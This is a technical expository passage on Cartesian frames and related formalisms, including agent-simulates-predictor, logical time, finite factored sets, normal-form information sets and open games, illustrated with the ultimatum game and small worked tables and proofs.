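A harder case is an agent that learns about its own decision before making it. One example is "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will conclude. In a comment under *Time in Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant explains that the agent chooses after receiving a proof that it will take a certain action, but its choice determines whether it receives that proof.

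We can put this into a table. Suppose the proof is always correct, and a world records only which proof the agent receives and what it then does. There are two possible worlds. In O, the agent receives a proof that it will one-box, and it one-boxes. In T, it receives a proof that it will two-box, and it two-boxes. The agent's options are its policies for responding to the proof:

| | c₁ | c₂ |
|---|---|---|
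| **one-box after either proof** | O | O |
| **two-box after either proof** | T | T |
| **do what the proof predicts** | O | T |

The two columns differ only for an agent that would do whatever the proof predicts. A fourth policy, "do the opposite of what the proof predicts", has no row because it would make either proof false.

Let S be the set {O}, the worlds with a proof of one-boxing. Each column contains both O and T. By the column lemma, an observable set contains all of a column or none of it, so S is not observable. To observe S, the agent would need the option to two-box if the proof is of one-boxing and one-box otherwise, which is the missing fourth policy.

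If the agent could instead observe S, each column would determine which proof the agent receives. Because proofs are correct, the column would also determine the action, so all the rows would be identical. An agent that fully observes the proof therefore has no choice about the action the proof predicts.

Some features of the proof can still be observable. Suppose the proof may be in either of two notations, whatever the agent does, and the worlds record which one. The agent can have a separate policy for each notation, which gives 3 × 3 = 9 rows and makes the notation observable, while the conclusion remains unobservable. Garrabrant similarly suggests that some details of the proof are not "true inputs" for the agent, because a proof the agent can understand must compress the agent's deliberation and so can't simply record every step.

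### Logical time

Garrabrant wants to say that deciding how to respond to the proof comes before the proof in "logical time", even though the agent reads the proof first. Logical time would order decisions and computations by what depends on what, in some generalised sense of causation, rather than by when they happen.

Externalizing puts the action before the proof in a small example. After acting, the agent can also keep the proof or throw it away, and each world includes this choice. Externalizing the partition of worlds by action gives a table with four columns, one for each of the agent's two constant policies and two for the policy of complying. Each column fixes the proof and the action. The agent can choose "keep" or "throw away" separately in each column, so there are 2⁴ = 16 rows, and the proof is observable. The agent can therefore use the proof to decide whether to keep it, but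 only once the decision between one box and two has moved into the environment. This order follows from our assumption that the proof is always correct, and the table doesn't explain how anyone could produce such a proof.

In a footnote to *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant applies the idea within a single computation. A high-level description of the computation might come before its exact details in logical time. In physical time the details come first, since a computer has to carry out the steps to get the result. If both orders are legitimate, they divide the world into variables in incompatible ways, and Garrabrant wants a theory that can reason with both. He says the "agent simulates predictor" problem makes him doubt that the world has one true set of variables, but he doesn't argue for this there.

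He also thinks frames are a step towards a notion of input that comes in degrees. He suggests, for example, requiring only some of the conditional options for an observation, such as those that depend continuously on what the agent observes.

To see what continuity would change, suppose that instead of a proof, the agent learns a predicted probability p that it will one-box. A policy is then a function f, where f(p) is the probability that the agent one-boxes after learning p. The prediction is accurate if f(p) = p. If f is continuous, an accurate prediction always exists, because f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so it must equal 0 somewhere. For example, the contrary policy f(p) = 1 − p makes the prediction p = 1/2 accurate, whereas no correct proof was compatible with the contrary policy in the table.

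Garrabrant also mentions Kakutani functions, which can return a set of responses rather than one and still have fixed points under suitable conditions. He hopes they would extend the theory to games in which two agents each choose a probabilistic strategy while knowing the other's. Each agent in such a game has infinitely many options, so a library restricted to finite frames could not represent the game. Garrabrant expects one would also want to assume continuity and compactness.

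### Uncertainty about logical facts

Someone who hasn't done the calculation may not know whether 1,000,003 is prime. This is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. It differs from uncertainty about the weather because only one answer is possible. The number is prime, so it is prime in every possible world.

Suppose an agent must say at once whether it is prime. If W contains only possible worlds, the table has one column:

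| | 1,000,003 is prime |
|---|---|
| **say yes** | right |
| **say no** | wrong |

According to this table, the agent can guarantee a right answer. In a sense it can, since it is free to say yes, but it doesn't know that yes is right. To represent its ignorance, we would add a second column, "1,000,003 is not prime", with the entries reversed. The agent could then no longer guarantee a right answer, as we wanted, but the worlds in the new column are contradictory.

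The prime detector in an earlier section avoided this problem because it could receive different numbers, so some possible worlds had a prime and others didn't. If the number is fixed, the modeller has to decide which impossible worlds to include. The agent should also stop considering the second column after it does the calculation, but the updateless series of frames keeps every world throughout.

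Garrabrant is concerned that frames, which he describes as "a very updateless ontology", treat unrealised possible worlds as objects, an assumption that fits badly with logical uncertainty. He calls extending the theory to cover logical uncertainty a major open problem. The proof example has the same difficulty. If the agent is a deterministic program, a complete analysis of it would show that O or T is impossible, yet the agent needs both worlds in its table to have a choice.

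### A world that records the agent's plan

We might try to embed an agent by adding its reasoning to the worlds. In the ultimatum game, the responder has four policies, and the proposer can offer 6 or 3. Suppose each world records the responder's whole policy as well as the offer, as a complete description of the responder's brain presumably would. Each of the table's eight cells is then a different world. The responder could observe the offer before this change but no longer can, although it has the same policies and receives the same information.

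**Claim.** If a table has at least two rows and no world appears in it twice, the only sets the agent observes are those that contain all of the table's worlds or none of them.

*Proof.* Suppose S is observable and contains some of the table's worlds but not all. By the column lemma, some column e lies inside S and some column f lies outside it. Take two different options a₀ and a₁. The agent needs an option a that matches a₀ in column e and a₁ in column f. Since no world appears twice, matching a₀ in one column means being a₀, and matching a₁ means being a₁. No option can be both. □

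In the ordinary table of the ultimatum game, "accept 6, accept 3" and "accept 6, reject 3" lead to the same world after an offer of 6. Because that world doesn't record how the responder would have answered an offer of 3, the responder's answer can depend on the offer in the exact sense that the definition requires. If the worlds did record the unused half of the plan, the dependence would no longer be exact. The same issue came up on a smaller scale in the example of the umbrella waiting in the hall on sunny days.

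A commenter under *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* raised a related objection from physics. If every pair of an option and an environment state leads to a different world, the table only records the two choices, so an interesting frame must send some different pairs to the same world. But the commenter argued that the microscopic laws of physics don't merge distinct states this way, so W must be an abstract, large-scale description of the world. The commenter then asked what is gained by using the same W for different agents if it is an abstraction made to suit one of them, and guessed that the answer involved subagents.

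### Whether frames describe embedded agents

The question about W matters for claims that frames describe embedded agents. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) uses frames to model agents because they offer many benefits of both dualistic and embedded models. It describes a frame as a dualistic division of the world "in which the agent is still embedded". Garrabrant and colleagues write that, within any frame, the agent is formally separate from the environment. Both descriptions can be true, but only if the embedding comes from W and the other frames over it, because the triple (A, E, ·) contains only the separation.

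Garrabrant responds that the separation between agent and environment belongs to a frame, not to the world. We can divide the same worlds between the team and its surroundings, between Alice and everything else, or between her right hand and everything else. Alice is the agent in one frame and part of Bob's environment in another. We can then use the relation ◁ to describe which agents are parts of which. This is an advance on models with a single fixed boundary, which can't do anything comparable.

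AIXI, Hutter's idealised learning agent, has such a boundary. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. Nothing in AIXI's environment can overwrite its policy. A frame can at least represent an agent's loss of influence. In the third umbrella table, every row has the same entry in the meteor's column, and the same would be true of a column for an accident that disables the agent.

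But choosing among many boundaries does not capture how an agent reasons about itself, because no frame contains the agent's model of its own workings or a limit on how much it can compute. Recent work on embedded agents addresses these matters by changing what the agent predicts. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* proves positive and negative results about "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions and percepts as a single sequence. Many people had assumed without proof that this direct approach fails.

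*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also builds on prediction, using the action-evidential rule from the last section. Under this rule, an agent's own action can be evidence about other agents. One reason the paper gives for using this rule instead of a causal one is that it allows forms of cooperation that causal decision theory doesn't. The rule also fits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. A bare frame doesn't support this kind of reasoning because its columns have no probabilities that an action could change.

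Having many frames also raises the question of which to use. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on a reference frame, because each of four conditions for agency depends on one. The paper doesn't define reference frames mathematically and leaves a formal proof for later. It suggests looking for principles for selecting frames, perhaps based on Daniel Dennett's view that we should treat a system as an agent when doing so is useful. Cartesian frames are mathematically defined, but they also lack a selection principle, so a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight is as valid as one in which Alice is the agent.

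### Which combinations stay inside an agent

If the defence of frames rests on relations among many of them, we need to know how those relations behave when agents combine. Garrabrant calls our current ability to describe agents within agents "pretty limited", and hopes frames will help us reason about committees, subcommittees and their members. To do this, we would want to know when combining two subagents of D gives another subagent of D.

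Whenever C₀ ◁ D and C₁ ◁ D, the product also satisfies C₀ & C₁ ◁ D. To see this, take a column x of C₀ & C₁ that comes from C₀. A morphism from C₀ & C₁ to C₀ keeps the first half of each plan and sends x back to itself. Since C₀ ◁ D, some morphism from C₀ to D covers x. The composite of these two morphisms covers x in the product. The same argument works for columns that come from C₁.

The sum of two subagents can fail to be a subagent. In the prisoner's dilemma with Bob, the Alice who can only cooperate and the Alice who can only defect are both additive subagents of Alice. Their sum has a column in which Bob copies her move, with payoffs 2 and 1. No column of Alice's own frame contains both payoffs, so no morphism from the sum to her frame covers this column.

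The tensor can fail too. Suppose Ann and Ben each go to the park or the cinema. If they meet, the world records where they met and whether the day is sunny or rainy. If they don't meet, it records only where each of them went.

| Ann and Ben | sun | rain |
|---|---|---|
| **both to the park** | park, sun | park, rain |
| **Ann to the park, Ben to the cinema** | missed (Ann at park) | missed (Ann at park) |
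| **Ann to the cinema, Ben to the park** | missed (Ben at park) | missed (Ben at park) |
| **both to the cinema** | cinema, sun | cinema, rain |

Ann and Ben are both subagents of this pair, but the tensor of their separate frames has four columns. One of the extra two has sun if they both go to the park and rain if they both go to the cinema. It belongs in the tensor because fixing either person's choice gives a column of the other's frame. For example, if Ben goes to the park, Ann faces a sunny day with Ben at the park, and if he goes to the cinema, she faces a rainy day with Ben at the cinema. No column of the pair's table contains both "park, sun" and "cinema, rain", so the tensor is not a subagent of the pair.

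In each of these examples, deleting the spurious columns gives D itself, which lies inside D. A theory of committees would need a general condition for when two subagents of D have such a combination inside D.

### Worlds that form rectangles

The tables of histories for games were partitions into rectangles. Garrabrant's exact condition for such a frame is that, for all options a₀ and a₁ and all environment states e₀ and e₁,

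if a₀ · e₀ = a₁ · e₁, then a₀ · e₀ = a₀ · e₁.

Exchanging the two pairs shows that a₁ · e₀ is also the same world. So each world w in the table has a set of options A_w and a set of environment states E_w such that a · e = w exactly when a is in A_w and e is in E_w. The cells containing w are the rectangle for w.

Each world then separates into a fact about the agent and a fact about the environment. When the agent who sees the weather ends up in ur, its policy was to carry an umbrella in rain, and it rained. In the example of Alice's button, P doesn't separate this way. Alice gets P if she presses when nobody else does, or if she doesn't press but someone else does. If nobody presses, the result is N. The three cells with P therefore make an L shape. If the worlds list who pressed, these cells become three different worlds and the condition holds. Garrabrant interprets the condition to mean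 that the description of the world is detailed enough to fit the division into agent and environment.

Garrabrant left open what more one can prove about these frames. They don't avoid every problem of coarse worlds. Ann and Ben's table and their separate frames all meet the condition, but the tensor still has two spurious columns. These columns disappear if the worlds record the weather even when Ann and Ben miss each other, because fixing either person's choice then ties the weather in one cell to the weather in the next.

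## Other accounts of the order of decisions

The rectangle condition helps identify tables that could come from a game tree, but it doesn't determine who moves first or what each player knows. Game theorists have addressed this by defining information sets directly on the table. Garrabrant's later theory of finite factored sets derives an order from independent factors. Open games take the order as given and build it into their basic operation.

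### Information sets without a tree

In a game tree, an information set is a group of points that the player who moves there can't tell apart. Two trees can have different information sets and still produce the same table of strategies and payoffs once we delete duplicate strategies. Economists call this table the reduced normal form. A plan may then look rational at every point of one tree but not of the other. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, address this problem by defining information sets on the reduced normal form.

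Their definition uses a property they call strategic independence, which we can write as a closure condition. Let R be a set of the player's rows and F a set of columns. R × F is a normal-form information set if, for any two rows in R, there is a row in R that agrees with the first in every column of F and with the second in every other column. The definition of an observable set is very similar:

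| | Observable set S | Normal-form information set R × F |
|---|---|---|
| **For any options a₀, a₁ in** | A | R |
| **there is an option a in** | A | R |
| **that matches a₀ when** | a · e is in S | e is in F |
| **and matches a₁** | otherwise | otherwise |

If S is observable, each column lies wholly inside or wholly outside S, by the column lemma. Let F be the set of columns inside S. Then a · e is in S exactly when e is in F, so A × F is an information set. Conversely, an information set A × F gives an observable set if no world appears both in a column in F and in a column outside F. The definitions therefore differ only in that, for an information set R × F, F need not correspond to any set of worlds and R need not contain all the player's rows.

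The payoff version of the ultimatum game, where the responder can't observe the offer, shows why the first difference matters. The four rows contain every combination of a reply to 6 and a reply to 3, so all four rows with the column "Offer 6" form an information set. The condition tests the column, not the resulting world, so the coarse description doesn't hide the responder's information.

The second difference lets us describe what a player learns partway through. In Yosef's original table for the three-digit game, Zoe's digit is not observable. But take the four rows that begin with 1, and the two columns in which Zoe answers a 1 with a 0. These rows contain every way the third digit could depend on Zoe's, so together with the two columns they form an information set. It represents Yosef's position after the digits 10. The same table contains his other three positions:

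| Digits so far | Yosef's rows | Zoe's columns |
|---|---|---|
| **00** | begin with 0 | picks 0, copies the first |
| **01** | begin with 0 | picks 1, negates the first |
| **10** | begin with 1 | picks 0, negates the first |
| **11** | begin with 1 | picks 1, copies the first |

This method only requires us to search the table for sets of rows and columns that meet the condition, whereas externalizing requires us to specify a partition for the moment after Yosef's first move. Restricting the rows to R works like a commitment. R × F is an information set when a player who has committed to R can still make the choice depend on F. Each information set therefore describes Yosef's position after one first digit, while the externalized frame covers both possible first digits.

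Mailath and colleagues use these structures to define counterparts of several solution concepts without using a tree. One is subgame perfection, which requires a plan to remain optimal in every part of the game that players could treat as a game of its own. For example, the responder's plan to accept 6 and reject 3 does as well as any other if the proposer offers 6. But in the information set for an offer of 3, rejecting gives the responder 0 and accepting gives 3, so we can see from the table alone that the plan is not optimal there.

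*Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games* (Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson, 1994) describes these information sets as capturing situations in which players can make certain decisions "as if they knew" that their opponents had chosen from a particular subset. The players need not actually know this. The responder who sets a machine before the offer arrives doesn't know the offer, but has the same information sets as one who hears it.

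### A table that fits no game tree

Swinkels and colleagues also ask when we can recover a tree from a table. They say a tree represents a table if, whenever the table allows a player to decide as if they knew something, the player in the tree does know it. They give an algorithm that finds such a tree if there is one, and a necessary and sufficient condition for one to exist. An earlier working paper by Mailath and the same co-authors states that some tables have no such tree.

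We can see how this happens in a small table with five worlds:

| | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r₁** | v | v | w |
| **r₂** | x | y | w |
| **r₃** | x | z | z |

The choice between r₁ and r₂ matters only in columns c₁ and c₂, so the row player can make it as if she knew that the column player had ruled out c₃. Similarly, she can choose between r₂ and r₃ as if she knew that c₁ had been ruled out. In a tree that represents the table, she can't make either choice before she has this information, so she would have nothing to decide if she moved first. The column player's choice between c₁ and c₂ likewise matters only if r₁ has been ruled out, and the choice between c₂ and c₃ matters only if r₃ has been ruled out, so neither player can go first.

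This table is a partition into rectangles, since the cells for each world form a rectangle. But the rectangle condition does not guarantee that a table lists the complete histories of a game. In a table of histories, two rows with different first moves have no history in common. Here r₁ and r₂ share w, and r₂ and r₃ share x, so all three rows would need the same first move. The columns overlap in the same way, so they would also need the same first move.

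### Time from independent factors

Information sets describe what a player can condition on, but they don't order arbitrary facts about the world. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) gives a definition of time that applies to any two partitions of a set, whether or not they describe an agent's choices.

A **factorization** of a finite set Q is a set B of partitions of Q, each with more than one part, such that any choice of one part from each partition gives parts with exactly one element in common. The partitions in B are called factors, and they work like coordinates, with their parts as the values. A set of four elements has four factorizations, and a set of eight has 1,681. A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization, whose single factor puts each element in its own part.

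The other definitions follow from this one:

- The **history** of a partition X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors whose values determine which part of X an element is in.
- X is **before** Y if h(X) is a subset of h(Y), and strictly before Y if h(Y) also contains something more.
- X and Y are **orthogonal** if their histories have no factor in common.

For example, let Q contain the two-bit strings 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let X be the partition by the first bit, Y the partition by the second, and V the partition by whether the bits differ (their exclusive-or). Any two of these partitions determine the third, so any two of them form a factorization:

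| Factors | h(X) | h(Y) | h(V) | Strictly later than the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X and V** | {X} | {X, V} | {V} | Y |
| **X and Y** | {X} | {Y} | {X, Y} | V |
| **Y and V** | {Y, V} | {Y} | {V} | X |

The four strings alone don't determine the order, but probabilities can. Suppose the first bit is 1 with probability 0.3, and the second bit copies it with a 10% chance of error. Then X and V are independent, because an error is equally likely after a 0 and after a 1. Y and V are dependent, and so are X and Y, since both bits are 1 with probability 0.27, whereas independence would require 0.3 × 0.34 = 0.102. Only the first factorization in the table fits these probabilities, and it places the first bit before the second.

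The conclusion doesn't depend on having only these four elements. Garrabrant allows a model to use a larger factored set, with a function that maps each element of that set to one of the observed worlds.

**Proposition.** If X and V are orthogonal in a model and V has more than one possible value, then X is strictly before Y.

*Proof.* Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V). Since X and V are orthogonal, h(X) and h(V) have nothing in common, so h(X) lies inside h(Y). Swapping X and V in this argument shows that h(V) also lies inside h(Y). As V can vary, h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X). □

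The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects this to data. Under the theorem, two partitions are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Data come from only one distribution, so inferring orthogonality from an observed independence assumes that the independence isn't a coincidence. This assumption fails for two fair, independent coin tosses. Every pair among X, Y and V is then independent, but no model can make all three pairs orthogonal, because Y and V together determine X. Garrabrant considers this problem a major obstacle to applying the theory to logical uncertainty.

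A second example in the paper orders three bits, where the third depends on the first only through the second. From three facts about independence and three about dependence, Garrabrant proves that the first bit is strictly before the second and the second strictly before the third. There are only eight possible strings, but the model has 12 elements because its third factor has three values, which set the third bit to 0, set it to 1 or copy the second bit. The extra elements distinguish a third bit that copies the second from one that happens to match it.

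Pearl's methods also infer order from independence but, in their basic form, can't handle variables that are functions of one another. Garrabrant considers every partition, including V, which the two bits determine. This is also why "before" can mean something other than earlier in clock time. In the paper's version of a puzzle from Nelson Goodman, a symbol has a number and a colour. Number and colour come "before" a concept that mixes them, such as "blue and 0, or green and 1", in the sense that they are more basic concepts.

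Newcomb's problem has the same structure as the two bits. Let X be the act, V whether the prediction is right, and Y whether the opaque box is full. Suppose the agent one-boxes 70% of the time and the predictor is right 99% of the time after either act, so X and V are independent. By the proposition, the act comes strictly before the contents of the box, although the predictor filled the box first. A partition of worlds doesn't distinguish the act from a disposition that settles it. If the predictor reads that disposition, the history of the contents contains the disposition's history, and so also the act's.

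### What happens to the agent

Every Cartesian frame with at least two options and two environment states gives a factored set with two factors. The set's elements are the pairs (a, e) of an option and an environment state. One factor records a, the other records e, and the evaluation function sends each pair to a world. Garrabrant says the only difference between the frame and the factored set is that the factored set doesn't record which factor is the agent. A multiplicative subagent corresponds to one of three factors, and two of them together represent the larger agent.

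Observation can still be defined, in a form close to the tensor definition. Let A be a partition into an agent's options, and let W be a partition that captures everything the agent cares about. The agent observes an event if A is orthogonal to whether the event occurs, and orthogonal to W given that it doesn't occur. To observe a whole partition, the agent must split into subagents, one for each part, and each subagent must be orthogonal to W outside its own part.

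The agent who sees the weather before choosing an umbrella fits this definition if we use three factors: the weather, a plan for rain and a plan for sun. On sunny days the umbrella depends only on the sunny plan, so the rainy plan is orthogonal to W there. On rainy days the sunny plan is orthogonal to W for the same reason. By contrast, the agent in Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging thought experiment doesn't observe the coin. A predictor tosses it and asks the agent for money if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, the predictor pays the agent only if the agent would have handed over the money when asked. The agent's policy affects the outcome whichever way the coin lands, so the second condition fails.

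Factored sets have the advantage of defining time without a series of partitions chosen in advance. Garrabrant thinks they succeed here, while the Cartesian frame approach "mostly fails at this goal". He also speculates that they might resolve cases where a decision seems to depend on its own effects. An agent's model of the effects is a coarser version of the effects themselves, so the model could come before the decision and the effects after it.

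The theory captures much less about agency. A factored set doesn't single out anyone who chooses freely, and it has no built-in distinction between an agent's options and the states the agent can't rule out. Garrabrant gives counterparts for observation and multiplicative subagents but none for additive subagents, such as an agent who has made a commitment. The theory is also restricted to the finite case, while the definition of a frame is not. For example, we can partition the outcomes of infinitely many coin tosses by whether heads comes up only finitely often. All the tosses together determine the answer, but we can always ignore any one of them. There is therefore no smallest set of tosses that determines the answer, so the partition has no history in the original sense.

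Later work has moved further towards causality. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) offers factored spaces as an alternative to causal graphs that represents both probabilistic and deterministic relationships at every level of abstraction. It defines structural independence and proves that it is equivalent to statistical independence in every distribution that factorizes over the space. This central result has the same form as the 2021 theorem. The paper is partly motivated by intelligent behaviour, but it studies how variables depend on one another, not what an agent can choose.

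### Open games

A frame has no place where the result of one decision can enter the next. Ghani, Hedges and colleagues (2016), in *Compositional Game Theory*, start from components that do. An open game from (X, S) to (Y, R) has four sets at its boundary. X contains what the players can observe, Y contains the moves they can make, R contains the utilities that come back to them, and S contains values that the game passes back to whatever came before it. Inside the boundary, the game has

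- a set Σ of strategy profiles;
- a play function, which takes a profile and an observation and returns a move;
- a coplay function, which takes a profile, an observation and a utility and returns a value in S;
- a best-response function, which takes an observation x and a function k from moves to utilities, and determines which profiles are best responses to which.

The values in S, called coutility, are the least familiar part. In the paper's example, you give a friend money to buy you a bottle of champagne. He buys it in a market you don't see, and the coplay function describes what he hands back.

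The play function on its own has the form of a Cartesian frame over Y, with Σ as the options and X as the environment states. Composing two games G and H requires the moves of G to be the observations of H. If σ is a profile for G and τ a profile for H, the combined play function is

P((σ, τ), x) = P_H(τ, P_G(σ, x)).

The result of the first game becomes a column of the second, whereas in a nested frame it becomes a row. The option for the combined game is the pair (σ, τ), which contains one decision from each game.

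To judge σ, the players in G also need to know what their moves lead to. For each possible move y, the composition rule computes how H would continue under τ and what utility would come back to G. Composing games in sequence therefore determines the players' incentives as well as the order of play.

In the ultimatum game, the proposer's component has no input and outputs an offer. The responder's component takes the offer as input and outputs an answer, so its strategies are the four policies described earlier. Under basic composition, components after the responder don't receive the offer, but the payoffs depend on both the offer and the answer. Ghani and colleagues solve this by adding a component that copies the offer, sending one copy to the responder and keeping the other for calculating the payoffs.

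The composed game has three equilibria:

| Offer | Responder's policy | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| **3** | accept 6, accept 3 | 9, 3 |
| **3** | reject 6, accept 3 | 9, 3 |
| **6** | accept 6, reject 3 | 6, 6 |

The third equilibrium relies on a threat to reject 3, which the responder would have no reason to carry out. It is still an equilibrium because the best-response condition tests only the responder's answer to the offer the proposer actually makes. Nash equilibrium is part of the definition of an open game. Ghani and colleagues say that repeated games will need subgame perfection and more general ways of composing games.

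The construction for sequential games has a different player move at each stage, which creates a further difficulty when one agent makes both decisions. Suppose an agent picks two bits in turn and receives 2 for 11, 1 for 00 and nothing otherwise. If we compose two separate decisions, "0, then always 0" is an equilibrium, because changing only the first bit gives 10 and changing only the second gives 01, and the agent receives nothing for either. An agent who chose the whole policy at once would pick 11. The components behave like time-slices of the agent, each of which treats the other's choice as fixed.

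Composition has other drawbacks. Grouping three games in different ways gives strategy sets with different brackets, so composition is associative only after we treat certain games as equivalent. That equivalence is based on strategies and best responses, and equivalent games can have different numbers of players. Once we close off the boundary, the prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to a game in which one player picks the largest of four numbers, because each game has four profiles, one of which is always the best response.

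The original theory covers only pure strategies. *Compositional Game Theory with Mixed Strategies* (2020) extends sequential composition to probabilistic strategies and uses it to model two firms deciding whether to enter a market. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) describes an extension to Bayesian games, in which players may lack information about one another.

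Open games also lack the symmetry between agent and environment. Moves travel forwards and utilities travel backwards. Ghani and colleagues point out that a component can turn a forward value into a backward one, but none can do the reverse. The theory therefore assumes a direction of time, and the modeller fixes the order of moves by choosing how to connect the components.

### The ultimatum game in four descriptions

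We can describe the ultimatum game as a factored set with three two-valued factors: the offer, the reply to 6 and the reply to 3. The set has eight elements, which map onto the four combinations of offer and answer. The history of the offer contains one factor, and the history of the answer contains all three, so the offer is strictly before the answer. But the responder's policy, which consists of the two replies, is orthogonal to the offer and therefore neither before nor after it. This description fits both the responder who sets a machine in advance and the one who waits to hear the offer.

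We couldn't confirm this order from probabilities over the four histories. Any such probabilities fit the model, because we can separately choose the chance of each offer and the chance that it is accepted once made. In this case the modeller has to supply the factors.

| Description | What the modeller supplies | How the offer precedes the answer | Beliefs or goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cartesian frame** | four policies, two offers and the resulting histories | the responder can observe "the offer was 6" | none |
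| **Normal-form information sets** | the same table, with payoffs as entries | all four rows with the column "Offer 6" form an information set | payoffs |
| **Finite factored set** | offer, reply to 6 and reply to 3 as factors | the offer's history is a proper subset of the answer's | optional probabilities that keep the factors independent |
| **Open games** | two components, their connection and the payoffs | the proposer's output is the responder's input | utilities and best responses |
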